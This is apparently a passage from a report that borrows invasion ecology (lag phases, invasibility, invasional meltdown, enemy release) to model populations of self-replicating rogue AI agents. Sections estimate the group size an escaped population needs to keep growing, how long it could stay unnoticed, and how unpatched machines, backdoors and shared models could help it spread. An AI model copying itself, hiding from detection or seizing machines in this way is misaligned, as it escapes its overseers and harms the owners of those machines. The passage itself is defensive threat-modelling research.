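In one example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to make up for its losses. The gain β is 0.035, so doubling the group cuts its chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The chance of failure must fall from 0.9 to 0.8, a ratio of 1.125. Raising that ratio to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, so the group must be about 28.9 times larger, or about 463 agents. The laboratory would see its 16 agents dwindle and might call the model safe, although a group of 500 would grow.

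These inputs are invented, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. The table starts with this example and changes one thing at a time. Crawley and Tanaka calculated the thresholds for the three alternative patterns of teamwork, and the other thresholds come from putting different values into their formula.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| The tested group succeeds 15% of the time, not 10% | 90 |
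| The population needs 25% success, not 20% | about 2,930 |
| Teamwork: useful work grows more slowly than the group (as N^0.72) | 1,714 |
| Teamwork: useful work levels off in large groups | 550 |
| Teamwork: large groups get in their own way | 761, and growth stops above 2,610 |

A modest improvement in the agents cuts the threshold by four-fifths, while one in the defence, enough to raise the required success rate from 20% to 25%, multiplies the threshold by six. If useful work levels off or falls in large groups and the gain from collaboration is also slightly smaller than in the example, groups of any size shrink, so there is no threshold.

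The model's most doubtful assumption is that a success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. This makes sense if the agents steal a password that opens a whole data centre, since every member can then start new instances there, but much less so if they break into one server with room for five more. Five new agents couldn't replace the losses of a very large group, so growth would stop. The model also assumes that computing power is unlimited, that the mix of agents stays the same, and that a large group loses the same fraction of its members as a small one. The last assumption may underestimate the losses of large groups, because a thousand intruders are probably easier to notice than ten.

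Average growth also overstates how a typical group does, because the whole group shares one attempt per interval and its luck doesn't even out as it would over hundreds of separate attempts. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, which fits the example. A success then increases the group by 80%, and a failure shrinks it by 20%. At a success rate of 20%, the average size across many groups stays constant, but only because a few lucky groups pull it up, while a typical group shrinks. A typical group grows only if the success rate is above about 28%, which requires about 7,800 agents by the same formula. The two thresholds are closer together when the gains and losses per interval are smaller.

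For evidence on whether success rises with group size as the model requires, Crawley and Tanaka use published results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, working in groups of 1, 4 and 16. On a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, the fitted values of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In the example, these values give thresholds from about 1,780 down to 88. Each fit rests on three points, many other curves would pass through them, and the test did not involve adding agents to a population. Zhan and colleagues tested up to 1,024 agents and found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of their number, but they used software reproduction tasks.

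The comparison with introduced species is weakest on group size. Most introduced animals arrive in small numbers, so bad luck and Allee effects stop many of them. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once, so a group that escaped might be far above any Allee threshold from the start. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want developers to enlarge groups of agents gradually, test each size in a controlled environment before using it, and repeat the estimate for every new generation of models.

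Those tests would have to measure how often groups of different sizes manage to add a working agent, how many they add when they succeed, and how quickly defenders remove them. Small effects take many runs to detect. In the worked example, increasing the group from 16 agents to 64 raises the success rate only from 10% to about 14%, and a laboratory would need roughly 900 runs at each size to detect that difference reliably.

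## The delay between arrival and rapid spread

An introduced species that survives its first years may stay scarce for a long time and then spread rapidly. Ecologists call this delay the lag phase, and it can arise in two ways. In an apparent lag, the population grows exponentially from the start, but for years it is too small for anyone to notice. In a true lag, the growth rate is low at first and rises later. Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, calls the first kind inherent and the second prolonged. Anyone who knows the growth rate can calculate when an apparent lag will end. The end of a true lag is much harder to predict because it depends on a change in the species or its surroundings.

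### Growth that nobody notices

A population that starts from one founder and doubles steadily needs about 20 doublings to reach a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). That takes 20 years if it doubles every year, and 60 days if it doubles every three days. Suppose the population doubles every year and nobody notices the species until there are 10,000 individuals. It goes unnoticed for a little over 13 years, then multiplies a hundredfold in less than seven. The spread seems sudden to observers, although the growth rate never changed.

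*Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* (Daehler 2009) describes an experiment in which Memmott and colleagues released insects in groups of different sizes and monitored them. Every group's growth was consistent with a simple exponential curve, but the smaller groups took longer to reach any given size, which could easily be mistaken for a lag.

Logarithms separate the two kinds of lag. If r is constant, then

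ln N(t) = ln N₀ + rt

so a graph of ln N against time is a straight line with slope r. In a true lag the line bends upwards. Suppose ten plants grow at r = 0.02 for 40 years and then at r = 0.5 for 20, while another ten grow at r = 0.18 throughout. Both populations reach about 490,000 after 60 years. After 40 years, however, the first has 22 plants and the second about 13,400. Somebody who had only the first and last counts couldn't tell which population had lagged.

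Many real data sets contain only a few population counts. In *Population growth lags in introduced species*, Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021) studied 36 introduced populations of deer, sheep and other hoofed mammals, and 28 of their data sets had only two counts. They compared each population's growth with the fastest that its lifespan and breeding rate would allow, and classed 17 populations as lagging because they grew significantly more slowly. Chital deer in Australia, for example, grew from four animals to 44,000 in 130 years, doubling about every 9.7 years when they could in theory have doubled every 2.4.

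The two deer counts would be the same whether hunting slowed growth throughout the 130 years or the population stagnated for a century and then grew suddenly. Only the second pattern is a true lag. The 17 populations are therefore possible cases of a lag, and most of them lack the counts needed to tell which pattern occurred.

### What ends a true lag

Sometimes the population is simply too small to do well, and a weak Allee effect slows its growth until its numbers rise.

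A species may also lack a partner. Most fig trees depend on their own kind of wasp for pollination, so a fig planted abroad can't produce viable seed until the wasp gets there too. Microbes may have a similar role. *Microbiome transfer from native to invasive species may increase invasion risk* considers whether newcomers pick up useful microbes from native species.

A change in climate or land use can turn a poor habitat into a good one. Kelly and colleagues mention two species that spread after a long delay. The heath banksia, an Australian shrub adapted to fire, stayed scarce in South Africa for over 40 years until several fires set off a rapid increase. The collared dove spread through Syria and Turkey in the 16th century, then lagged for about 200 years, and probably benefited from a changing climate and human changes to the land. Larkin (2011), in *Lengths and correlates of lag phases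 in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, suggests that introduced shrubs in the American Midwest had short lags partly because fire suppression let woody plants grow in what had been open prairie and savanna.

Better-adapted genes can arrive with a later introduction or arise by mutation. Or the species may already be well adapted but have started in the wrong place. In *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024) tested this last idea on 553 cases in which a plant had lagged in a particular region. In 81% of them, the average climate of the places where botanists found the plant changed significantly once it began to spread. On average, 44% of the later records came from outside the range of climates in the earlier ones.

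Any plant that spreads will meet new climates, so Robeck and colleagues split the records of 1,849 plants without a lag into an early and a late part. The shifts were smaller than in the plants with a lag, which supports their idea but doesn't prove it. Some plants with a lag had as few as 15 records from the lag phase, so they may already have been growing in climates where nobody had collected them. The shift was also smaller for plants with more early records, as we would expect if missing records explained part of it.

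*Invasion lags* (Coutts, Helmstedt and Bennett, 2018) argues that ecologists can't infer the process behind a lag from its pattern. A fire, a new pollinator and another shipment of seeds could all produce the same pattern.

### Lags in old plant collections

Regular surveys would be the best way to measure lags, but few begin until a species is already spreading, so researchers mostly rely on herbaria, which are collections of dried plants labeled with where and when they were collected. They use the number of specimens of a species collected each year as a rough measure of how common it was.

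This measure also depends on how much botanists collected. Suppose a plant always makes up 2% of the introduced plants added to a herbarium. If botanists add 100 introduced plants a year until 1950 and 1,000 a year afterwards, the herbarium gains two specimens of this plant a year until 1950 and 20 a year afterwards. The plant appears to start spreading rapidly in 1950, even though only the rate of collecting changed.

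Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens (2015), in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, correct for this with the model

nₜ ~ Poisson(Nₜ e^f(t))

Here nₜ is the number of specimens of the species from year t, Nₜ is the number of specimens of all introduced plants from that year, and f(t) tracks how common the species is relative to other introduced plants. The Poisson distribution describes the random scatter in counts. They fit one model in which f stays constant and others in which it is constant at first and then changes. They count a species as having a lag if one of the models with a change fits better, after a penalty for extra complexity, and f rises after the first change.

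Earlier researchers, including Larkin, had used a method from *Lag phases in alien plant invasions* (Aikio, Duncan and Hulme, 2010). The method also adjusts for collecting effort, but it fits curves to the running total of specimens. Each year's total includes the specimens from all earlier years, so an early error carries into every later point, and the results look more certain than they are. When Hyndman and colleagues reanalysed the same records, the share of cases with a lag fell from 95% to 28% in New Zealand and from 77% to 40% in the Midwest.

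Even the better method is unreliable when the records are poor. Botanists collected no specimens of one pasture grass on New Zealand's South Island for over six decades. The method finds a 92-year lag if we assume that the grass was rare in the years without specimens, but no significant lag if we assume that nobody looked for it. For sea rocket, a beach plant, the method finds a 52-year lag in Australia, but collectors found the plant in Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria during those years, so it was apparently already spreading across the continent.

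The model also can't correct for botanists who start looking for a particular plant because they have heard it is a pest. Their searching makes the end of a lag look more sudden than it was. Late discovery, by contrast, makes lags look too short. For example, the first South African specimen of serrated tussock, a grass, dates from 1952, but farmers knew the plant before 1930.

### How long lags last

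Published estimates range from a few years to centuries, partly because researchers measure different delays.

| Source | Plants | Delay measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowarik | Woody plants introduced to Europe | Introduction to first escape from cultivation | Average of 131 years for shrubs, 170 for trees |
| Daehler | 23 plants that became pests in Hawaii | Planting to first recorded escape | Average of 14 years for woody plants, 5 for herbs |
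| Larkin | 257 plant records in the Midwest | First specimen to faster increase | Lag in 77%, averaging 47 years |
| Hyndman and colleagues | The same 257 | The same, with the corrected method | Lag in 40%, averaging 33 years |
| Robeck and colleagues | 5,711 plant records in nine regions | The same, with the corrected method | Lag in 35%, averaging 40 years |

The gap between the first two rows is very large. Daehler reports 1995 figures from Ingo Kowarik, who compared the dates when plants appeared on planting lists with the dates when they appeared in published surveys of the local flora. Such surveys may be published decades apart, so a plant could escape cultivation long before anyone recorded it.

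The Hawaiian plants were watched more closely. In 1919 the botanist Harold Lyon began directing the planting of hundreds of species in a valley near Honolulu, usually 6 to 30 plants of each, and from 1921 to 1950 he and a colleague reported every year on which species were escaping. All 23 species that later became pests escaped within 22 years of planting, and none started escaping between 23 and 89 years after planting.

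Better observation probably explains only part of the difference. Tropical plants can grow all year, and Lyon planted them beside suitable wild land, whereas a tree in a European city garden may have nowhere to seed itself. Some of the species with long delays in Kowarik's data came from warmer climates and may have been unable to spread until Europe warmed. Daehler's dates are also imperfect. Sixteen of the 23 first escapes fall between 1937 and 1943, although the planting dates of those 16 species span 15 years, so some may have escaped earlier without Lyon noticing.

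Robeck and colleagues provide the best general estimate, because they corrected for collecting effort and covered 3,505 species. The longest lag they found was 320 years, for the sycamore maple in the United Kingdom, where it was first recorded in 1613. They also compared 1,292 species that had established themselves in more than one region. Of these, 58% lagged in some regions but not in others, 30% lagged nowhere and 12% lagged everywhere. So for most species, a lag depends at least partly on the place, and a species that spreads rapidly in one country may not do so in the next. The 35% figure may be too low, because the study required at least 15 specimens of each plant and so would tend to miss species that were still scarce.

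### Invasion debt

If species take decades to establish and spread, today's invasions partly reflect the trade of earlier generations, and today's trade has consequences that nobody can see yet. Essl, Dullinger and colleagues tested this in *Socioeconomic legacy yields an invasion debt* (2011), using ten groups of organisms, from mosses to mammals, in 28 European countries. The number of established introduced species in a country was more closely related to economic and social indicators from 1900 than to those from 2000, even though most introductions happened after 1950. The link with the 1900 indicators was weaker for birds and insects, which disperse easily. *Capacity of countries to reduce biological invasions* (2022) also found that older data on trade and governance predicted recent numbers better than recent data did, though its data went back only to 1996.

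"Invasion debt" is the establishment and spread still to come from species that people have already introduced. *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations* (Duncan, 2021) analyses it with a hazard function, which gives the chance that a species establishes in a given year if it hasn't done so yet. Suppose a country has 1,000 species of garden plant that will all eventually escape and establish, each with a 1% chance per year. After 50 years, about 395 will have done so. Even if the country then bans all imports, the remaining species, roughly 605, will still establish eventually.

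More trade adds species to the debt, but Duncan uses British records to argue that it also shortens the lags. If each of the 1,000 plants had a 2% chance of establishing each year, 636 would establish within 50 years, leaving 364 in the debt. The debt would be smaller only because more of the damage had already begun.

### Quiet periods in AI populations

Apparent lags have an obvious counterpart. If a population of AI agents doubled every three days, which is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate, and nobody noticed fewer than 10,000 instances, one founder would go unnoticed for about 40 days. Twenty days later there would be a million instances. Sixty days without any sign of rogue agents would therefore be good evidence against a population that had started 60 days earlier and doubled at this rate. It would reveal nothing about one that started last month, or one that doubled every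 30 days and would take about 400 days to reach 10,000. (Agents that hid on purpose could stay unnoticed for longer.)

A new generation of models could end a true lag, much as the arrival of better-adapted genes does. In the Palisade experiment, the success rate of Claude models at installing another model rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. If a self-copying agent improved as much, and each instance had ten attempts, R would rise from about 0.6 to 8. A plant population needs generations to replace its genes, but agents could switch to a better open-weight model as soon as they downloaded it, if their hardware could run it.

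Newly exposed hardware would be like a change in land use. A security flaw in a popular device, or a smaller model that runs on cheaper chips, could open millions of machines to agents that previously had few targets. Missing pollinators have no close counterpart, because an agent doesn't need another species to reproduce.

A true lag also requires the agents to last until conditions improve. A group with R below 1 would normally die out first, unless people kept it going or restarted it from saved files. Open-weight models are already stored on many computers, like plants in gardens, and their developers can't recall them. They amount to an invasion debt if future software or hardware would let them sustain a population, but nobody knows whether it would.

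A quiet period is some evidence that an introduced species is safe, but many future invaders may still look harmless. Suppose that 10 of every 100 introduced plants will become invasive, and that 35% of those lag while the rest spread visibly at once. After a few years, 6.5 of the 10 have spread, and the other 3.5 are among the 93.5 plants that are still quiet. The chance that a quiet plant will become invasive has fallen from 10% to about 3.7%, but more than a third of the invaders are still undetected. For AI agents, nobody knows what share will become invasive or what share of those will lag, and the conditions that could end a lag change within months. Crooks recommends assuming that any introduced species could do harm, because even a long period of consistent behaviour can be a poor predictor of what a species will do later.

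A sudden rise in reports would also be hard to interpret. Security teams probably search harder for rogue agents after an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, as botanists do for a plant they have heard is a pest. The teams would then find more agents even if the total number stayed the same. To detect real growth, they would have to record how many systems they searched each month, including those where they found nothing.

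## What makes a place easy to invade

Many plants spread immediately in one country but lag for decades in another, so the place matters as well as the species. Ecologists call a place's susceptibility to invasion its invasibility, and 23 of the 39 hypotheses that Musseau and colleagues compiled address it. One of the best known is Charles Elton's 1958 argument that communities with more species are harder to invade.

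### Do more species keep invaders out?

Elton reasoned that different species use different resources. One grass may draw water from just below the surface and a shrub from deeper down, while a spring flower finishes growing before either shades it. A community with more species therefore leaves less light, water and food for a newcomer. It is also more likely to include something that eats the newcomer. Ecologists now use "biotic resistance" to mean any reduction in an invader's success caused by the resident species.

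Experiments mostly support Elton. Researchers typically sow small plots with few or many native species and then add an introduced plant. The plots share the same soil and weather, so differences in how well the introduced plant does should come from the natives. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) combined 240 experiments on all kinds of biotic resistance. On average, resistance lowered an introduced plant's performance by 0.77 standard deviations (95% range 0.67 to 0.86). If performance follows a bell curve, the average plant that faced resistance did worse than about 78% of the plants that didn't.

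Most of the experiments behind that average compared plots with and without native competitors, or with and without plant-eating animals, so it doesn't measure the effect of diversity. Competition had the strongest effect. The 48 studies that compared the most diverse communities with the least diverse found that diversity reduced the newcomers' growth and reproduction, but not their survival. An earlier synthesis by Levine, Adler and Yelenik (2004), *Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions*, similarly found that resident species mostly limit how abundant an invader becomes, with little evidence that they ever repel an invasion completely.

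Large-scale surveys often find the opposite of what Elton predicted, a conflict that Fridley and colleagues named the invasion paradox in 2007. *Location-scale models and cross validation to advance quantitative evidence synthesis* (Blowes, 2026) reanalysed 204 correlations between the numbers of native and introduced plant species, which Peng and colleagues had collected from 101 surveys. The correlation was positive on average, and stronger where surveyors counted species in larger sampling units.

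The usual explanation, which *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions* also gives, is that good conditions suit both native and introduced species. Suppose that in a dry region, plots with 5 native species have 3 introduced ones, and plots with 10 natives have only 1. In a fertile region, plots with 20 natives have 9 introduced species, and plots with 25 have 7. Within each region, plots with more native species have fewer introduced ones. But across both regions combined, plots with more native species tend to have more introduced ones.

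This explanation allows Elton to be right about small plots, but surveys of them don't reliably show a negative relationship either. *Scale dependency in native–exotic richness relationships revisited* (Guo 2022) therefore proposed changing "negative" to "non-consistent" in the standard diagram of the paradox. The support is even weaker for vertebrates. *What we know and don't know about invasive vertebrates in Europe* (Jeschke 2011) cites three studies that tested Elton's idea, and none supported it.

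*Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions* (Delavaux, Crowther and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of trees, separates whether a plot has any introduced trees from how large a share they make up, which other surveys combine. It started from 471,888 forest plots, of which 4.9% contained at least one introduced tree species, and analysed a balanced sample of 17,738. Whether a plot had any introduced trees depended more on its distance from a shipping port than on its native diversity. Among the plots that had some, those with more diverse native trees had a smaller share of introduced ones. Ports probably matter because more seeds and saplings arrive near them, which is another example of propagule pressure.

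Both results are weaker than they sound. Given a random invaded plot and a random uninvaded one, the model would identify the invaded plot about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It explained nearly 70% of the variation in the share of species that were introduced, but this is partly because adding native species lowers that share even if they don't resist invaders. One introduced species is half of the total alongside one native species and a tenth alongside nine. When Delavaux and colleagues instead measured the introduced trees' share of trunk area, which is less affected by this problem, the model explained at most 14% of the variation. Native diversity probably limits invasions, but it doesn't predict well where they will occur.

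### Unused resources

Davis, Grime and Thompson (2000), in *Fluctuating resources in plant communities*, thought that ecologists had been asking the wrong question. They argued that a community's invasibility isn't a fixed property but changes from year to year, and even within a year, with the amount of unused resources:

unused resources = supply − use by residents

Suppose a meadow receives 100 units of water and its plants use 95, which leaves 5 for a newcomer. A wet year that raises the supply to 120 leaves 25. If a fire instead kills a fifth of the plants, water use falls to 76 and leaves 24. If both happen together, 44 units are left, nearly nine times the original amount. Fairly small changes in supply or use can therefore make a large difference to a newcomer, provided its seeds arrive while the extra water is available.

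The theory implies that a place with more species isn't necessarily harder or easier to invade, since two species can use nearly all the resources in a stable place and fifty can leave a lot unused in a variable one. It also explains why the same kind of event, such as a drought, can have opposite effects. A mild drought makes a grassland harder to invade because there is less water to spare, but a drought that kills plants opens gaps and makes the grassland easier to invade once rain returns.

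In one test, Burke and Grime added nutrients to a British limestone grassland, disturbed parts of it and introduced seeds. The newcomers did best where there were extra nutrients, and spread especially fast where there was disturbance too. In another, on trees invading old fields, Davis and colleagues varied the water supply and the competing plants' use of water separately. The trees' success followed the amount of unused water, whether it came from more supply or less use. This second experiment is the better test because the theory predicts exactly that equivalence. But the proposers of the theory had a hand in both, and the invaders in the grassland were native British plants. (Davis and colleagues see no problem in that, since they think the same process governs native and introduced colonists.)

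Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018) partly support the theory in *The fluctuating resource hypothesis explains invasibility*. They agree that how efficiently a community uses resources best explains how easy it is to invade, but they found that the theory doesn't explain why introduced plants in particular do so well after a disturbance. In their study, the shift towards introduced plants came mainly from annuals, which were more common among the available introduced species than among the natives. People may simply have imported many plants that grow well on disturbed ground.

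*Nutrient fluctuation has different effects on a tropical invader*, an experiment with 315 artificial plant communities, suggests how Elton's idea and the newer theory might fit together. Fluctuating nutrients had less effect on the invader's success in communities with more species. A diverse community may be better at using up a sudden surplus of nutrients before a newcomer can.

Disturbance does more than free resources. *The role of anthropogenic disturbance and invasion of yellow crazy ant* lists several ways human activity helps invasive ants: it makes conditions moister and food easier to find, weakens the native ants that would resist, and brings in the invaders themselves. So if a roadside is full of introduced species, we can't tell from that alone whether digging made it easier to invade or traffic delivered more seeds.

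### Invasional meltdown

In 1999 Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle proposed that introduced species, instead of resisting newcomers, can make the next invasion easier. They defined invasional meltdown as a process in which introduced species help one another survive or do harm, so that both the invaders and their effects accumulate faster and faster.

One introduced species can help another indirectly. *Revisiting invasional meltdown* (Ricciardi and Simberloff, 2025) describes ponds in western North America where bluegill, an introduced fish, eat the dragonfly nymphs that would otherwise eat the tadpoles of introduced American bullfrogs. Simberloff and Von Holle also counted cases in which one species benefits and the other is unaffected.

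The best-documented case is on Christmas Island, an Australian territory of about 134 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. Rainforest covers most of it, and red land crabs dominate the forest floor, where they eat seedlings and fallen leaves. The yellow crazy ant arrived in the early 20th century and stayed rare for decades. Then it began to form supercolonies, which have many queens and thousands of workers per square metre. Researchers detected the first in 1989, and by 2001 supercolonies covered about 25 square kilometres, a quarter of the rainforest.

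The ants' partners were scale insects, which suck sap from trees and excrete a sugary liquid called honeydew, which the ants ate. Where ants were abundant, the scale insects multiplied too. The ants also killed the crabs by spraying formic acid over their eyes and mouthparts, then nested in their burrows. *Invasional 'meltdown' on an oceanic island* (O'Dowd, Green and Lake, 2003) cites an estimate that the ants killed 10 to 15 million crabs, between a quarter and a third of the island's crab population.

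O'Dowd, Green and Lake measured the effects by pairing six invaded sites with six similar uninvaded ones, each within 200 metres of its match. The ants had reached the invaded sites only one or two years before.

| Average measurement | Invaded forest | Uninvaded forest |
|---|---|---|
| Crab burrows per 80 m² | 2.3 | 95.7 |
| Dead crabs per 80 m² | 51.8 | 0 |
| Ground covered by leaf litter | 87% | 43% |
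| Seedlings per 80 m² | 1,376 | 45 |
| Scale insects per 20 cm of stem | 115 | 8 |
| Trees with dieback | 51% | 18% |

Without crabs, leaves piled up and seedlings survived in huge numbers. In the canopy, scale insects drained sap from the trees, and mould grew on their honeydew and blocked the light. The sites weren't assigned at random, so they might have differed before the ants came. But when researchers had earlier removed crabs from small plots, the forest floor changed in the same ways, which makes the ants a much more likely explanation.

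O'Dowd and colleagues predicted that the loss of the crabs would let in more invaders, and it did. The giant African land snail was already on the island, but crabs had kept it out of the rainforest. In *Secondary invasion*, Green and colleagues modelled seven years of records, and in their model supercolonies made a snail invasion 253 times as likely. The snails failed to invade intact forest where crabs were still abundant, and Green and colleagues concluded that the snails benefited from the absence of a predator. O'Loughlin (2016) points out that losing the crabs also left more leaf litter, which gives snails food and shelter, and that only experiments with every combination of crabs and litter can separate the two effects.

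O'Dowd and colleagues didn't know whether one of the two main scale insects was introduced or native, although Ricciardi and Simberloff now describe it as recently introduced. If it were native, part of the central partnership would be between an invader and a native species.

### How common is meltdown?

Researchers have documented many pairs of introduced species in which one helps the other. *Structuring evidence for invasional meltdown* (Braga, Gómez-Aparicio and colleagues, 2018) found broad support for the hypothesis, but also biases and gaps in the evidence. The paper calls for researchers to distinguish one-way help, mutual help and interactions among three or more species. Ricciardi and Simberloff accept that researchers have rarely shown invasions and their combined effects accelerating across a whole community. Simberloff had already complained in *Two's company?* (2015) that many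 people use the term "invasional meltdown" loosely.

Critics doubt that help between individuals always affects a population. An introduced bee may pollinate an introduced plant, for example, but the plant won't become more common if it already had enough pollinators. Even where the help affects the population, it may matter less than competition or the absence of enemies.

A rising count of introduced species can't settle the matter. Let S be the number of established introduced species in a lake that gains one a year at first, and suppose that each raises the yearly rate by 0.03:

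dS/dt = 1 + 0.03S, which gives S(t) = (e^(0.03t) − 1)/0.03

Suppose a lake gains introduced species at a rate that starts at one a year, and each new species raises that rate by 0.03 a year. After 50 years the lake has 116 introduced species, compared with 50 if they had no effect on one another and 26 if each lowered the rate by 0.03. The same formula, and the same 116 species, would result if the species had no effect on one another and shipping grew by 3% a year.

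The North American Great Lakes illustrate this difficulty. DeVanna and colleagues argued in 2011 that there was no meltdown there, because two kinds of mussel provided most of the help, the mussels helped native species about as often, and the species they helped hadn't gone on to help others. Ricciardi and Simberloff reply that a single helper is enough under the original definition, and that the natives didn't resist later invaders. They also describe a longer chain in which the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish, contributed to a collapse of native lake trout. This let the alewife, a small introduced fish, multiply and become food for introduced salmon. But they concede that changes in shipping and other transport largely explain the rate of invasion. The lakes are therefore good evidence that introduced species help one another, but much weaker evidence that this help sped up invasions.

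### Idle and unpatched machines

For AI agents, the closest counterpart to unused resources is computing power they can reach and use. An idle computer isn't necessarily available to them, because it has an owner and usually access controls, whereas bare soil is open to any seed that lands on it. If 1% of a million computers had powerful enough chips and 2% had a weakness an agent could exploit, only about 200 would have both, assuming the two are unrelated.

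The number of vulnerable computers can rise suddenly when somebody discovers a flaw in widely used software, and then falls as owners install the fix. According to Davis and colleagues, a place should be easiest to invade when residents are slow to use a surplus of resources, and slow patching has had a similar effect on computers. Microsoft released a fix for one Windows flaw in March 2017, but many owners had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry worm used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers. WannaCry was a small program that could run on almost any of them, whereas AI agents need much more computing power, so this history is only suggestive about AI agents.

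A sudden fall in the price of computing would be like a wet year for plants. An agent with a fixed budget could rent twice as many instances if the price halved. But legitimate users would also rent more, just as established plants take up most of the extra rain. Agents that steal computing power would gain less from lower prices, unless owners bought more machines and guarded them badly. No study seems to have measured any of these effects for AI agents.

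### One software system everywhere

In 2003 the security researcher Dan Geer and several colleagues warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, in which one flaw could expose most of the world's computers. The danger resembles that of a plant disease, which can wipe out a field of genetically identical crops but only part of a mixed one. This differs from Elton's mechanism, because a mixture of operating systems doesn't use up resources that an intruder needs.

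Suppose that each instance of a worm reaches 20 computers at random before somebody removes it, and succeeds on 10% of those that run the software it targets. If a share s of all computers run that software, then

R = 20 × 0.1 × s = 2s

The worm can spread only if more than half of all computers run the same software. At 90%, R is 1.8, and at 40% it is 0.8. Variety helps only if the systems also have different flaws. In 2011, Garcia and colleagues examined about 15 years of records of flaws in 11 operating systems and found that several combinations had few in common.

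Variety has drawbacks, though. If each system has a 10% chance of an exploitable flaw in a given month, an organisation that uses one system has a 10% chance of exposing all its computers. One that divides its computers equally among five systems has a 41% chance of exposing some of them, but usually only a fifth at a time. The average exposure is the same, but diversity makes a total loss much less likely and a small breach more likely. This loosely resembles the finding that diverse plant communities limit invaders without keeping them out. The organisation also has to maintain five systems instead of one, and may patch each more slowly.

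Variety among the computers in a network may protect less well against AI agents than against ordinary worms, because a worm carries a fixed set of exploits while an agent can look for new ones. The Palisade and Anthropic experiments showed some of this flexibility. Agents dealt with new weaknesses in one and unfamiliar hardware in the other, but the targets were easy, so the experiments don't show how much protection a varied, well-defended network would lose.

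Companies could also be easier to invade if many of them run the same AI model, because a text that misleads one instance into helping an intruder might mislead the others too.

### Malware that leaves a way in

Computer security has clear cases of one intruder helping another. In January 2004 the MyDoom worm opened a hidden entrance, or backdoor, on the computers it infected. Two weeks later another worm, Doomjuice, spread by looking for computers with that backdoor. It couldn't have spread without MyDoom, much as the snails on Christmas Island couldn't enter the rainforest while the crabs were there. Criminals also sell one another access to networks they have broken into, so the buyer doesn't need the skill to break in.

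An AI agent could use backdoors in the same way, and might need less skill to replicate if ordinary malware had already opened suitable machines. Malware that switches off security software could help it indirectly, as the ants helped the snails by killing crabs. But intruders don't always help later ones, since some botnets lock out their rivals. The known cases also resemble the pairs of species in which ecologists have often seen one invader help another. They aren't examples of accelerating invasion across a whole community, which ecologists have rarely shown. A rise in the number of infected computers wouldn't demonstrate such an acceleration, because a growing number of attackers could cause the same rise.

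## Missing enemies and unprepared natives

An introduced species has usually evolved apart from the native species around it, which can help it in two ways. It may have left behind the predators, parasites and diseases that kept its numbers down at home, which ecologists call enemy release. The natives may also fail to recognise or resist it because they have never met anything like it, which ecologists call naivety. Either could explain why a species that is unremarkable at home overruns another continent. Ecologists have tested both ideas many times, with mixed results.

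### The enemies an invader leaves behind

*Hypothesis Description*, by Heger, Jeschke and colleagues, traces the idea of enemy release back at least to a 1915 remark by the Swiss botanist Albert Thellung. It defines enemy release as the claim that reduced pressure from enemies in the new range contributes to a species' success there. (Earlier definitions referred to an absence of enemies, but a new range almost always has some.) The claim has three parts, each of which needs its own evidence: the species has fewer enemies abroad than at home, it therefore suffers less damage, and its population therefore grows faster.

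Torchin and Mitchell (2004) give several reasons why enemies go missing. The founders may not carry them. If 5% of the animals at home have a parasite, ten founders picked at random have about a 60% chance of bringing none. Some parasites need two or more host species in turn, and one of these may be absent from the new place. Other parasites die out because the new population is too sparse at first for them to pass from host to host.

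In 2003 Mark Torchin and colleagues compared the parasites of 26 introduced animals, from molluscs to mammals, in their old and new ranges. According to UCSB's *Researchers find invasive species are healthy species*, an animal had on average 16 parasite species in its old range, brought fewer than three of them to the new one and picked up about four others there. A parallel study, Mitchell and Power's *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens* (2003), examined 473 European plants that now grow in the United States. Wild plants had 90% fewer species of rust, smut and mildew fungi there than in Europe, and crops had 64% fewer. The number of virus species fell by only 24%, perhaps because viruses can infect a wider range of hosts.

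Such counts can mislead if researchers have searched one range more thoroughly, or if the species occupies a larger area at home. Both studies tried to allow for both problems. Counting species can also miss a drop in how common an enemy is. One smut fungus infects the flowers of bladder campion in both Europe and North America, so a species count would show no escape from it, but it was present in 36% of the European populations and only 8% of the American ones.

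Even a reliable count says little about how much an invader gains. Torchin and Mitchell express the gain as

release = Σ(M × V) at home − Σ(M × V) abroad

where M is the average number of parasites of one species per host, V is the harm that each parasite does, and Σ means adding up over all the parasite species. Suppose an animal has 15 mild parasites at home, each with M = 1 and V = 0.001, and one that castrates its host, with M = 0.2 and V = 0.5. The total burden is 0.115. An animal that leaves 13 of the mild parasites behind has lost most of its enemies but only 0.013 of the burden. One that leaves only the castrating parasite behind has lost 0.1. When Torchin and Mitchell wrote, they knew of no study that had measured every term in the formula.

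The European green crab may have invaded new regions without its most important parasite. In Europe, a parasitic barnacle castrates the crabs, and Torchin and colleagues found that crabs were small and rare where the barnacle was common. This is only a correlation, and other differences between the sites could have contributed to it.

### Whether fewer enemies means less damage

Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues (2023), in *The great escape*, measured leaf damage on 16 plant species at five sites in Europe, where the plants are native, and seven in Australia, where they are introduced. From 11,600 measurements, they estimated that leaves in Europe had 6.55 times as much damage (95% range about 3 to 14). All 16 species tended to have more damage in Europe, but the difference was statistically significant in only half.

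Studies that compare introduced plants with native ones get a different result. *Global Study of Plant‐Herbivore Interactions* (2025) used data on 788 populations of 504 species and found no overall difference in damage. *The role of enemy release, tolerance and resistance in plant invasions* (2010), a meta-analysis by Chun, van Kleunen and Dawson, also found that invaders suffered no less damage than natives. In Schultheis, Berardi and Lau's *No release for the wicked* (2015), the invasive species had the most insect damage.

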